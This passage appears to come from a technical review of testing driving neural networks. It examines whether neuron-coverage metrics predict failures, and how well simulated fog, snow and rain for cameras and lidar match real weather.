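Researchers expected a test suite that activates more neurons to expose more of a network's faults, by analogy with statement coverage in ordinary software. The early tools offered little evidence for this because they combined coverage with image changes that cause failures anyway. Pei and colleagues tested DeepXplore's coverage term separately on digit recognition, where the tool found fewer disagreements with the term than without it. Later studies examined whether high-coverage suites contain more failures and whether retraining on images that raise coverage improves the network.

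### Finer ways to count

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, accepted the analogy but considered the original measure too crude. DeepXplore applies one threshold to all neurons, although some vary slightly around a high value and others vary widely around a low one. It also rescales each layer's outputs separately for every image, so 0.3 on one image may not mean the same as 0.3 on another. Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to ordinary test sets. These images contain small pixel changes computed to make a network answer wrongly. Neuron coverage barely changed at any of the four thresholds tested.

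Three of their own five measures start from the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, while the two top-k measures compare the neurons within each layer:

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections and gives the share of sections that the tests reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage gives the share of the regions below and above those ranges that the tests reach.
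- Strong neuron activation coverage considers only the regions above the ranges.
- Top-k neuron coverage gives the share of neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test.
- Top-k neuron patterns are the different combinations of most active neurons that the tests produce.

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 2 in training, and four tests produce 0.1, 0.3, 1.7 and 2.4. With *k* = 4, the tests reach the first and last sections, so the neuron's multisection coverage is 50%. The output of 2.4 also reaches one of its two boundary regions.

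Adding adversarial images did raise these measures. In LeNet-4, a small digit-recognition network, images from one attack raised multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% with *k* = 10,000, and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. Ma and colleagues concluded that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects, though they cautioned that it does not guarantee new ones. But the adversarial images also doubled the test suite from 10,000 to 20,000 images, and the study did not check how much 10,000 more ordinary images would have raised coverage.

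The pattern count depends almost entirely on the size of the test suite. In ResNet-50, a large image-recognition network, 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 patterns, and 10,000 images, half of them adversarial, produced 9,998. Almost every image has its own pattern, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) later compared ordinary with adversarial images on this measure, which had not been done, and found that both raised the count at about the same rate.

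Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, offered an explanation for the early successes. If one divides a network's internal states finely enough, adversarial examples turn up almost everywhere among them, while natural images are sparse. A search built to produce adversarial images will then find failures in whichever states it explores, and the rise in coverage may be a by-product. Li and colleagues also found no correlation between a test suite's coverage and the number of natural images in it that the network got wrong, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022). That finding matters more for driving, because conditions such as a low sun produce natural images, not computed noise patterns.

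### Raising coverage on purpose

The largest test of the premise comes from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard attacks so that each would raise coverage as well as cause errors. One of the attacks, named CW after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network answer wrongly. In its extended form it minimises

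*a* · *L*(*h*(*x* + δ), *y*) + ‖δ‖∞ + λ · Σₗ div(outₗ(*x* + δ), *U*).

Here *h* is the network, *y* is the correct answer for image *x*, and *L*, weighted by *a*, falls as the attack gets closer to success. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. The last term, which is new, measures how far the activations in each layer *l* are from a uniform distribution *U*, so a larger λ pushes inactive neurons to become active. The other attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient of the error in repeated steps while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

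Harel-Canada and colleagues produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks by varying the attack, the target layer and λ. Each suite began with 100 images, spread equally over the possible answers. Four of the networks recognise digits, two recognise objects, and two are the Dave-2 steering variants that Pei and colleagues had used. For each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold, they correlated each suite's coverage with the share of images on which the attack succeeded. With four thresholds, this gave 64 correlations. They also examined whether the images still looked natural and whether the network's answers remained evenly spread, a property they call output impartiality.

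| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations of any strength |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

For defects, 23 correlations were positive, including weak ones, and 33 were negative, of which only one was strong (−0.83). These figures suggest that there is no dependable link between coverage and defects more than they suggest that higher coverage is harmful. Both strong positive correlations (0.76 and 0.75) came from one digit network under the CW attack. Under PGD, the same network at the same thresholds gave −0.16 and −0.10.

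For the first Dave-2 variant, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. For the second, they were between −0.10 and 0 under PGD, and the CW attack gave no usable correlation. Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the range of steering angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees to decide when an output was wrong, so a change of less than a degree can count as a defect if it crosses the edge of an interval. The extended attacks were also poor at raising coverage in these networks at high thresholds. In the first variant, coverage fell by an average of 6% of its original value at a threshold of 0.5 and by 16% at 0.75. The lower thresholds are a fairer test of the premise, and the correlations there were weak, whether positive or negative.

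Some of the negative results probably reflect a conflict built into the method. The average attack succeeded on 65% of images with λ at 0, 53% with λ at 1 and 35% with λ at 100,000. A search that has to pursue a second goal will often do worse on the first, whatever the second goal is. The experiment therefore shows that pursuing coverage during an attack lowers its success rate, but not that failures are rare among images that activate new neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim a lack of correlation and warn against making coverage the objective of test generation, but they do not call it useless. Their defects are also all successful adversarial attacks, so the counts don't show whether coverage helps find failures in fog or glare.

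The impartiality result has a plausible counterpart in driving. The measure, Pielou's evenness, is

*J* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *S*,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in class *i* and *S* is the number of classes. If a network spreads its answers equally over ten classes, *J* is 1. If half the answers are "3" and half are "8", *J* drops to 0.30. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some classes activate more neurons than others to begin with, so raising coverage pushes images towards those classes. In Tian and colleagues' tests, the coverage of the steering network Epoch tended to rise with the steering angle, so a coverage-guided search might collect frames from one end of the steering range and neglect the rest.

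### Retraining on images that raise coverage

Developers use failing tests to repair ordinary software. The nearest equivalent for a network is to add the images it gets wrong to the training data and retrain it. Yan and colleagues used this method to examine whether coverage and quality rise together. They enlarged the training sets of eight networks that recognise digits, objects or house numbers. In each of ten steps, they added 250 adversarial images, chosen because they raised coverage the most, and retrained the network. Coverage rose throughout, but none of their robustness measures improved steadily with it. Across all networks, every correlation between a coverage measure and a robustness measure was between −0.4 and 0.4.

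They also compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool that changes the brightness of images and blurs, rotates and shifts them, with the PGD attack. The networks misread between 62% and 94% of DeepHunter's images and between 89% and 100% of PGD's. PGD had the higher rate on seven of the eight networks and changed the pixels far less. However, this was not a direct test of coverage. PGD computes which way to move each pixel to increase the error, whereas DeepHunter tries random changes and keeps those that help, so PGD would be expected to have the higher rate even if coverage were a good guide. Yan and colleagues got stronger evidence by restricting an attack so that coverage could hardly change. The attack still succeeded on almost 100% of images, so a network can have plenty of failures that activate few or no new neurons.

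Retraining on one tool's images did little to protect networks against the other's. Networks retrained on coverage-guided images usually improved on images of that kind, but PGD attacks still succeeded almost every time. Training against PGD raised the house-number networks' accuracy under that attack to about 45% to 51%, but lowered their accuracy on DeepHunter's images by roughly 5 percentage points. This favours DeepHunter, because its blur and brightness changes expose weaknesses that PGD training doesn't fix, and a car's camera is more likely to encounter blur than computed noise. However, the advantage may come from the image changes rather than the coverage measure that selects among them.

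Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger network and added satellite images as a fourth dataset. To isolate the contribution of coverage, they altered the images with DeepHunter and kept only those that the network got wrong. They retrained one set of networks on failing images that activated new neurons and another on failing images that activated no new ones. The two sets did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures of quality, with *p*-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The comparison could have missed a small advantage, so it does not prove that the two kinds of image are equally useful. But it should have shown an advantage if activating new neurons were a good sign of a valuable test.

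Pavlitskaya and colleagues made a similar comparison on a task closer to driving, the detection of people in crowded scenes. Their detector, YOLOv3, draws a box around each person it finds. They scored it by mean average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false detections. An altered image counted as a bug if the detector's precision on it dropped to 60% of the original value or less, or to 30% in a stricter version. In some runs the altered image also had to reach higher coverage than the original. They then retrained the detector on its normal training data plus the bugs, and measured the relative gain in precision:

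| Alterations in the retraining images | Images in the final test | Gain with the coverage condition | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, such as brightness and scaling | Clean | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Natural | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |

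The coverage condition brought no visible benefit. Detectors retrained without it did slightly better in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are too small to show that the condition does harm, because the right-hand column averages only two detectors per type of alteration and individual detectors varied by ten points or more. Part of every gain may also come from the additional training images, since performance on clean images improved by about a quarter too.

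The original detector's neuron coverage also barely changed when its precision fell. At a threshold of 0.5, clean images activated 56.4% of its neurons, adversarial images 57.0% and corrupted images 56.1%. Precision on the same three sets was 43.5%, 28.7% and 25.3%. The corrupted images reduced precision the most but activated slightly fewer neurons than the clean ones. In the low-sun example, a frame in which glare hides the pedestrian might likewise activate fewer neurons than a clear frame, and a search for higher coverage would then discard an image the tester needs.

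### Measuring a whole layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, attributed the weakness of neuron coverage to measuring each neuron separately. Neurons in a layer work together, so their joint behaviour can change while each remains "covered". In a small digit-recognition network, images of the numeral 1 were enough to activate both of the neurons that Yuan and colleagues plotted, so threshold coverage of those two neurons would be complete before the network was tested on any other digit.

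Their alternative, Neural Coverage, measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread and how they vary together. For each pair of neurons it uses the covariance, which is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer *l* with *m* neurons,

NLCₗ = (1/*m*²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ)|,

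and the score of the network is the sum over all layers. There is no threshold to choose. Yuan and colleagues tested the measure on nine networks for images and text. They reported that it tracked the diversity of test suites, and that searches guided by it found more varied errors in more natural-looking inputs.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this score is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron, the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The score falls by more than a third, even though the suite still contains the original tests and the new ones may be valuable.

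Yuan and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they update the score only when a test raises it, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the ±10 pair comes first, the score is 100 and the ±5 pair changes nothing. If the ±5 pair comes first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 after the ±10 pair. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling two standard image test sets 20 times each and scoring three networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied images, the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%. A developer could not trust a 5% difference between two suites if shuffling one can change its score by 10%.

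The sum also loses much of the information in the covariances. Kim and colleagues give the example of two layers, each with three neurons that all have a variance of 4. In one layer, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values in each covariance matrix add up to 16, so Neural Coverage gives both layers 16/9 ≈ 1.78. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the outputs fill. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. However, the determinant takes longer to compute and can still fall when a tester adds tests. In the image networks they examined, the last layer alone contributed over 89% of the total, even though the score is meant to combine all the layers.

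Kim and colleagues also doubt some of the supporting evidence. Yuan and colleagues had ranked test suites in advance and checked whether each measure reproduced the ranking. For instance, they assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. Kim and colleagues compared two such suites on 101 deliberately damaged versions of a network. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the weakly altered images 46, which is nearly a tie but contradicts the assumed order. Kim and colleagues do not object to the design of the other experiment, in which Neural Coverage guided the search for new inputs, and they accept that the measure may be useful for that purpose. However, it has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

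### Distance from the training data and coverage of the inputs

Kim and Yoo, two of these critics, had earlier helped to develop a rival measure called surprise adequacy, which compares the network's activations on a new image with those on the training images. Yan and colleagues describe two versions. One estimates the density *f*(*x*) of training activations around those of the new image and defines surprise as −log *f*(*x*). The other divides the distance to the nearest training image in the class the network chose by the distance to the nearest one in a different class. If these distances are 2 and 4, the surprise is 0.5. A value above 1 means the image resembles another class more than the chosen one. The second version needs distinct classes, so it does not apply directly to a steering angle.

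Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into buckets fixed in advance and measures the share that a test suite fills, so adding a test can never lower the score. A suite scores well if it includes familiar, somewhat unusual and very unusual images, which suits testers who want unfamiliar conditions. The developers reported that retraining with such images raised accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, however, the surprise measures correlated with robustness no better than the others did. The network may also handle an unfamiliar image correctly.

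Input distribution coverage is calculated from the test images rather than from the tested network's neurons. As Kim and colleagues explain, a separate network compresses images into a short list of features, and the tester counts how many combinations of feature values the suite contains. Five features with four ranges each form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations, so there are 160 pairwise combinations in total. A suite that includes 120 of them has 75% coverage. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It also fits the idea of an edge case as a rare combination of ordinary conditions, and it works without access to the driving network's weights. But the learned features may not correspond to anything a driver would recognise, and they may not represent low sun, for example, if it was missing from the images used to learn them.

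Coverage might also help testers choose among existing images. A test fleet records far more frames than people can label, and many are nearly identical. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 studies, treats selecting and ranking tests as a separate use of coverage, meant to reduce labelling costs. This use requires only that coverage reflect variety, which is a weaker requirement than predicting failure. The review still lists the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

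Kim and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 100 images. They made noisy copies of the chosen images and measured how far the average activations differed from those of the full CIFAR-10 test set. The difference was 0.0114 when all the images came from a single cluster of similar activations, about 0.00008 with one image from each of 100 clusters, and about 0.00006 with a random choice. Avoiding near-copies brought the averages much closer to those of the full set, but random choice worked just as well. A random sample mostly reproduces common situations, however, so a tester looking for rare ones would still need another way to find them.

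It is uncertain how far these results apply to current driving systems. The two steering networks in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across an image. Many newer driving networks are transformers, which divide the input into pieces and combine information from all of them. Even for Dave-2, researchers count neurons differently. Pei and colleagues counted 844 to 1,560 neurons in their variants, while Harel-Canada and colleagues counted 82,669 in the two they took from that work, presumably because they treated every position in a filter's output as a separate neuron. With a transformer, a tester has to decide whether to count a unit once or once for every piece of the input, and the coverage figure will depend on that choice.

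## Simulating rain, fog and snow for cameras and lidar

*DeepTest* added fog with photo filters that ignored distance. Physical weather models instead compute how water or ice affects light on its way to the sensor. A tester applies such a model to a recording made in clear weather, chooses how dense the rain, fog or snow should be, and keeps the labels people have already drawn around cars and pedestrians. The models range from a short formula for fog in a camera image to simulations that place individual snowflakes in the path of a laser.

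### Fog in a camera image

Fog droplets scatter light in all directions. Some of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, while some daylight that was travelling elsewhere ends up in the lens. Koschmieder's law, the standard model, combines the two effects for each pixel *x*:

*I*(*x*) = *J*(*x*) · *t*(*x*) + *A* · (1 − *t*(*x*)),  with *t*(*x*) = e^(−β*d*(*x*)).

*J*(*x*) is the pixel's value in the clear image and *I*(*x*) is its value in the foggy one. The transmission *t*(*x*) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the atmospheric light *A* is the colour and brightness of the fog. Transmission depends on the distance *d*(*x*) between the camera and the object and on the attenuation coefficient β, which is larger in thicker fog.

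Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which transmission has dropped to 5%. Setting e^(−β*d*) = 0.05 gives a visibility of about 3/β, so a visibility of 100 metres means that β is about 0.03 per metre. From 50 metres away, e^(−1.5) ≈ 22% of an object's light reaches the camera. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the pale wall behind it 0.6 and the fog 0.8. At 50 metres, the coat appears as 0.67 and the wall as 0.76. The difference between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.09, and at 100 metres it would be 0.02.

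The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which recordings seldom include. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, compared two networks that estimate these distances. Marigold-DC, which fills the gaps between lidar measurements, had a typical error of 1.9 metres. Depth Pro, which uses the image alone, had a typical error of 3.9 metres, but they chose it anyway. In one of their frames, Marigold-DC placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, where it would keep about a quarter of its clear-weather colour in the example fog. Depth Pro placed it more than 2 kilometres away, where the fog would hide it completely. By comparison, a 4-metre error on a car at 50 metres only changes the transmission from 22% to about 20%.

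The value of *A* can also be wrong. If the software samples it from a blue sky, the fog turns blue, although real fog droplets scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang measured more than 2,000 photographs of real daytime fog and restricted *A* to a neutral grey between 0.64 and 0.86. In 440 paired comparisons, people preferred the resulting images to those of an older method 93% of the time, though this measures only how the fog looks to people.

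The formula also produces even fog when β is the same across the whole scene. Real fog drifts in patches, so some researchers vary β at random from place to place.

### What fog does to lidar

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, on the way to the object and on the way back, so fog multiplies the power returning from an object at distance *R* by e^(−2β*R*). In the example of 100 metres' visibility and an object at 50 metres, this factor is e^(−3) ≈ 5%, compared with 22% for the camera.

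The droplets also reflect some of the laser light themselves. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, modelled both effects for each point of a clear recording:

1. Multiply the point's recorded intensity by e^(−2β*R*) to get the weakened echo of the object.
2. Compute the echo of the fog at steps of 10 centimetres between the sensor and the object, and find its peak.
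3. If the object's echo is stronger than this peak, leave the point where it is and lower its intensity.
4. If the fog's echo is stronger, move the point to the distance of the peak, with some random scatter.

When the software moves a point, it removes a measurement from the object and adds a false one in mid-air. A distant car can disappear this way while a cloud of false points builds up near the sensor. In one real foggy scene, Hahner and colleagues found many false points on the open side of the road but few on the side with a hillside, because the hillside's echo was stronger than the fog's. Their model produced a similar half-circle of noise in a comparable scene.

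Hahner and colleagues didn't know how the lidar adjusts its gain, so they rescaled the simulated intensities to fill the sensor's range. They also tuned the reflectivity of objects until the intensities resembled those in real fog. Droplet size adds further uncertainty because two fogs with the same visibility can send back different amounts of laser light. In *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024), a simulation that included droplet sizes lowered car detection accuracy by about 10% in strong advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface.

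A lidar's point cloud contains only the echoes that the sensor's signal processing keeps. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset that records the complete returning signal, shows that the usual method of picking peaks discards most echoes from objects in dense fog. A lidar with better signal processing might recover some of them, so a simulation tuned to one sensor may underestimate what another can detect.

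### Snow, one flake at a time

Fog droplets are so small and numerous that an average describes them well, but a single snowflake can block a noticeable part of a laser beam. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) therefore scatters virtual flakes around the sensor, with sizes and numbers that depend on the snowfall rate. For each beam, the simulation finds the flakes in its path, calculates how much of the beam each one covers, adds up the echoes and reports the strongest.

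In one snowfall simulation, the lidar beam widens by 3 millimetres per metre. A 3-millimetre flake covers a fifth of the beam's width at 5 metres, where the beam is 15 millimetres wide, but only a fiftieth at 50 metres, where it is 150 millimetres wide. Echoes also weaken with the square of distance, so the near flake returns about 1,000 times as much power as the far one. Most false points should therefore appear close to the car. Beams that meet no flake keep their original measurement, whereas an older simulation called LISA weakened all points according to their distance.

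Snow usually comes with wet roads, where a thin film of water reflects much of the laser light forward, away from the sensor. Hahner and colleagues calculated this loss from the beam's angle and the water's depth, and deleted road points whose echo fell below the sensor's noise. In the real snow recordings they examined, wet roads were the main reason for missing road points.

### Why rain is harder

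Falling raindrops weaken and scatter light much as fog and snow do. A simulator can draw them as streaks in camera images or treat them as obstacles in a lidar beam. However, much of the trouble rain causes comes from water that has already landed.

A drop on the lens or windscreen bends light and smears part of the picture. It stays in place for many frames until it runs down or a wiper removes it, so it can hide the same pedestrian throughout an approach. The formula for fog cannot describe this effect, because the loss of detail depends on where the drop is, not on how far away the object is. The simulator would have to model the shape of each drop, the focus of the camera, the airflow and the wiper.

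A wet road reflects headlights, traffic signals and other cars. At night, a camera may record a red light twice, once on its pole and once upside down on the asphalt. Adding these reflections to a dry recording requires information about what they would show, including objects outside the frame. Reflections also vary with water depth, so a puddle in a wheel rut reflects more than the crown of the road.

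Spray from other vehicles hangs in a cloud behind their wheels and depends on speed, tyres and the amount of water on the road. A tested car that keeps a longer distance enters less of the cloud. If a tester adds spray to fixed recordings, the system cannot reduce its exposure by dropping back.

Generative models, like the one behind DeepRoad, need no separate formula for each of these effects. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) reports that a text prompt for rain reduced the share of valid lidar returns by 26% in one motorway scene. In *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) combined a learned model with physical limits on how a signal can weaken. They found that the simulated intensity patterns closely matched those in real lidar recordings from snow and rain.

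### Real weather and artificial rain

Checking any of these models requires recordings from real bad weather, which are scarce. Seeing Through Fog, one of the main collections, has 12,997 labelled samples from cameras and lidar. Its dense-fog test set contains 786 scenes with 1,186 cars and 490 pedestrians but only 28 cyclists. ACDC contains street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Other sets are tiny. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Recording more is slow, and Mohamed and Huang point out that fewer people travel in dense fog, so each image contains fewer objects to detect.

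Weather chambers produce rain or fog on demand, with a real sensor and a real target. However, the setting on the control panel is a poor description of the weather inside. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite calibrations of two European facilities, CARISSMA and Cerema's PAVIN platform:

| Facility | Rainfall setting (mm/h) | Measured rainfall (mm/h) |
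|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

At its highest setting in the table, CARISSMA delivered 38% less rain than the operator had asked for.

Artificial rain can fall at the right rate but with drops of the wrong size and speed. Xia and colleagues measured drop size and speed at 45 points under three nozzles and compared them with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain. The artificial rain contained too many small, slow drops. At a given rainfall rate, the total area of water in the sensor's path is proportional to 1/(*D* · *v*), where *D* is the diameter of the drops and *v* their speed. If both are half their natural values, that area is four times as large as in natural rain at the same rate.

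The rain was also uneven. At the same setting, two paths about half a metre apart averaged 11.3 and 6.4 mm/h. Xia and colleagues therefore rate each possible sensor path instead of the whole chamber, and compare lidar readings from each path with 728 recordings from real rain. Their two best paths scored 0.43 and 0.46 for the realism of the drops, where 1 is a perfect match.

Differences in the drops and spray pattern may explain some odd results. In an experiment at Cerema that Xia and colleagues describe, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain became heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The researchers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which had altered both the drops and the pattern. A developer who knew only the nominal rainfall might have concluded that the lidar works better in very heavy rain than in moderate rain.

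Chamber fog has similar limits. *Seeing Through Fog* presents a lidar fog model designed to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre chamber. Hahner and colleagues made their own model partly because the older one handled false returns only by a rule of thumb. *Fog-FWL* has 7,527 frames from a real sensor, but so far it contains only artificial fog.

### Comparing losses in simulated and real weather

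A direct check is to run the same network on simulated and real bad weather and compare its scores. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using networks trained on clear images to assign every pixel to a class such as road or person. They scored the networks on real images from ACDC and on clear images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, then examined whether the networks that did well on one set also did well on the other.

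| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial damage is a reliable stand-in overall, but their separate results are much stronger for snow than for fog. The squared correlation, which gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, is about 75% for snow but only 12% for fog. The artificial fog is a flat image effect that ignores distance, which may be why it predicted performance so poorly. The artificial snow looks wrong to a human viewer but still ranked the networks well. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, perhaps because a semi-transparent layer of frost hides similar details.

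A correlation also does not measure the size of the losses. If every network scored 20 points higher in simulated snow than in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect. A developer could use the simulation to choose the best of several networks, but not to decide whether it is good enough to drive in snow.

*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared detection scores in real and simulated snow and fog. The team drove about 700 kilometres around Beijing in winter, recorded both conditions, and used several published software packages to add them to clear recordings. They trained one lidar detector and one camera detector on clear data, then measured how well each found cars. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

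| Sensor and weather | Score in real weather | Scores in simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, light snow | 54.1 | 15.1 to 33.2 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6 to 33.2 |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |

The camera rows omit the Robo3D package, which scored 38.8 in every condition, presumably because it is made for lidar and left the images unchanged.

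For cameras, simulated light snow was close to real light snow, but simulated fog was far too mild. Even in the closest simulation, the detector scored almost three times as high as in real fog, so a developer who relied on it could overestimate the detector's performance. For lidar, scores were about 35% lower in simulated fog than in real fog, so a developer could see problems that real fog would not cause.

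However, the real and simulated tests show different streets and different traffic, which may account for much of the lidar gap. A score of 33.2 appears repeatedly in the lidar results, for several packages and for conditions as different as snow and bright light. It is probably the detector's score on the clear recordings before any package altered them. If so, the detector did better in real snow (54.1) than in the clear scenes used for the simulation, so those scenes must have been harder to begin with. The camera comparison has the same weakness, although a drop from 38.8 to 22.7 in simulated fog and a score of 7.9 in real fog are consistent with the simulated fog being too thin.

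A cleaner comparison would use the same scene twice. ACDC partly does this by pairing bad-weather images with clear images of the same places, but the traffic differs between the two. In a weather chamber, a tester could record a fixed target in clear air, add simulated fog to that recording, then turn on the fog machine and record the target again. Any difference between the two foggy recordings would come from the fog model or from the chamber's own fog.

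### Better training and correct prediction

Researchers often support a weather model by showing that a detector trained with it does better in real bad weather. Both of Hahner and colleagues' studies include this kind of test on Seeing Through Fog. These are the scores for cars, again in average precision:

| Detector and real weather | Trained on clear data only | Trained with simulated weather added |
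|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN, dense fog | 46.00 | 47.38 |
| PointPillars, dense fog | 35.23 | 39.14 |
| PV-RCNN, heavy snow | 39.69 | 41.79 |
| PointPillars, heavy snow | 30.85 | 31.38 |

The fog and snow rows are not comparable with each other, because the snow study required detected boxes to fit the cars more tightly. The gains are small. PV-RCNN scored 77.05 in clear weather and 31 points lower in dense fog. Training with simulated fog recovered 1.4 of those points, but the pedestrian score in dense fog fell slightly, from 41.92 to 40.65. Training cannot recover some of the loss, because the lidar never recorded the missing data points.

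Simulating the right physics seems to matter. When Hahner and colleagues trained PV-RCNN with simulated fog and tested it in heavy snow, it scored 38.19, lower than when it was trained without simulated weather. *WILD SAM* (2026) reports consistent improvements from combining simulated rain and snow with real recordings of the same weather.

Simulated weather can also make a detector worse. Mohamed and Huang trained a detector on artificial fog and then on real fog. With the usual settings, it scored lower than a detector trained only on real fog. When they let the later training change the network ten times faster, it scored higher by up to 0.0117 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran each setting only once, on a test set of about 170 images, so this small lead may be due to chance. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a lidar detector scored 37.1 in real light snow after training only on simulated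 weather, and 54.1 after training on clear-weather data.

None of these results establishes whether a failure in simulated weather predicts a real one. Training can benefit even from inaccurate fog. A network trained in fog twice as thick as it should be may still learn not to rely on distant details, but testing it in the same fog would produce failures that never happen on the road.

A simulation can reproduce the average failure rate without reproducing failures in the same scenes. Suppose 100 scenes are each recorded in real fog and also simulated from a clear recording, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 40 of the real scenes and 40 of the simulated ones. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, only about 16 scenes fail in both. About 24 fail only in simulation, and about 24 of the 60 that pass in simulation fail in real fog. An engineer who used the simulation to find scenes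 where the detector needs fixing would do no better than by picking scenes at random.

To test the prediction, researchers would have to count such matches scene by scene, then check whether a missed detection changes what the vehicle does. Few studies connect detection to driving behaviour in this way. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the reality gap, of which only 61 report measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

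### What a car should do in fog

Even with perfectly simulated fog, a tester still needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the car drove correctly. *DeepTest* and DeepRoad check that the steering angle stays roughly the same in any weather, and *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists a similar rule under which neither the density nor the direction of fog may affect steering. This is reasonable for a car following a bend, since the bend is the same in fog. If the rule also covered speed, a car would pass by driving as fast in fog as in clear weather, which is dangerous.

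Suppose a car can detect a pedestrian at a distance *D*, needs a time τ to react and brakes at a rate *a*. It can stop in time only if its speed is no higher than

*v* = −*a*τ + √(*a*²τ² + 2*aD*).

With τ = 0.5 seconds and *a* = 7 metres per second squared, a car that detects pedestrians at 100 metres can travel at up to 123 km/h and still stop in time. If fog cuts the detection distance to 30 metres, the limit drops to 62 km/h. A car that keeps driving at its clear-weather speed of 100 km/h will hit the pedestrian at about 84 km/h. A rule that requires the "same output as in clear weather" would pass this car and fail one that slows to 60 km/h.

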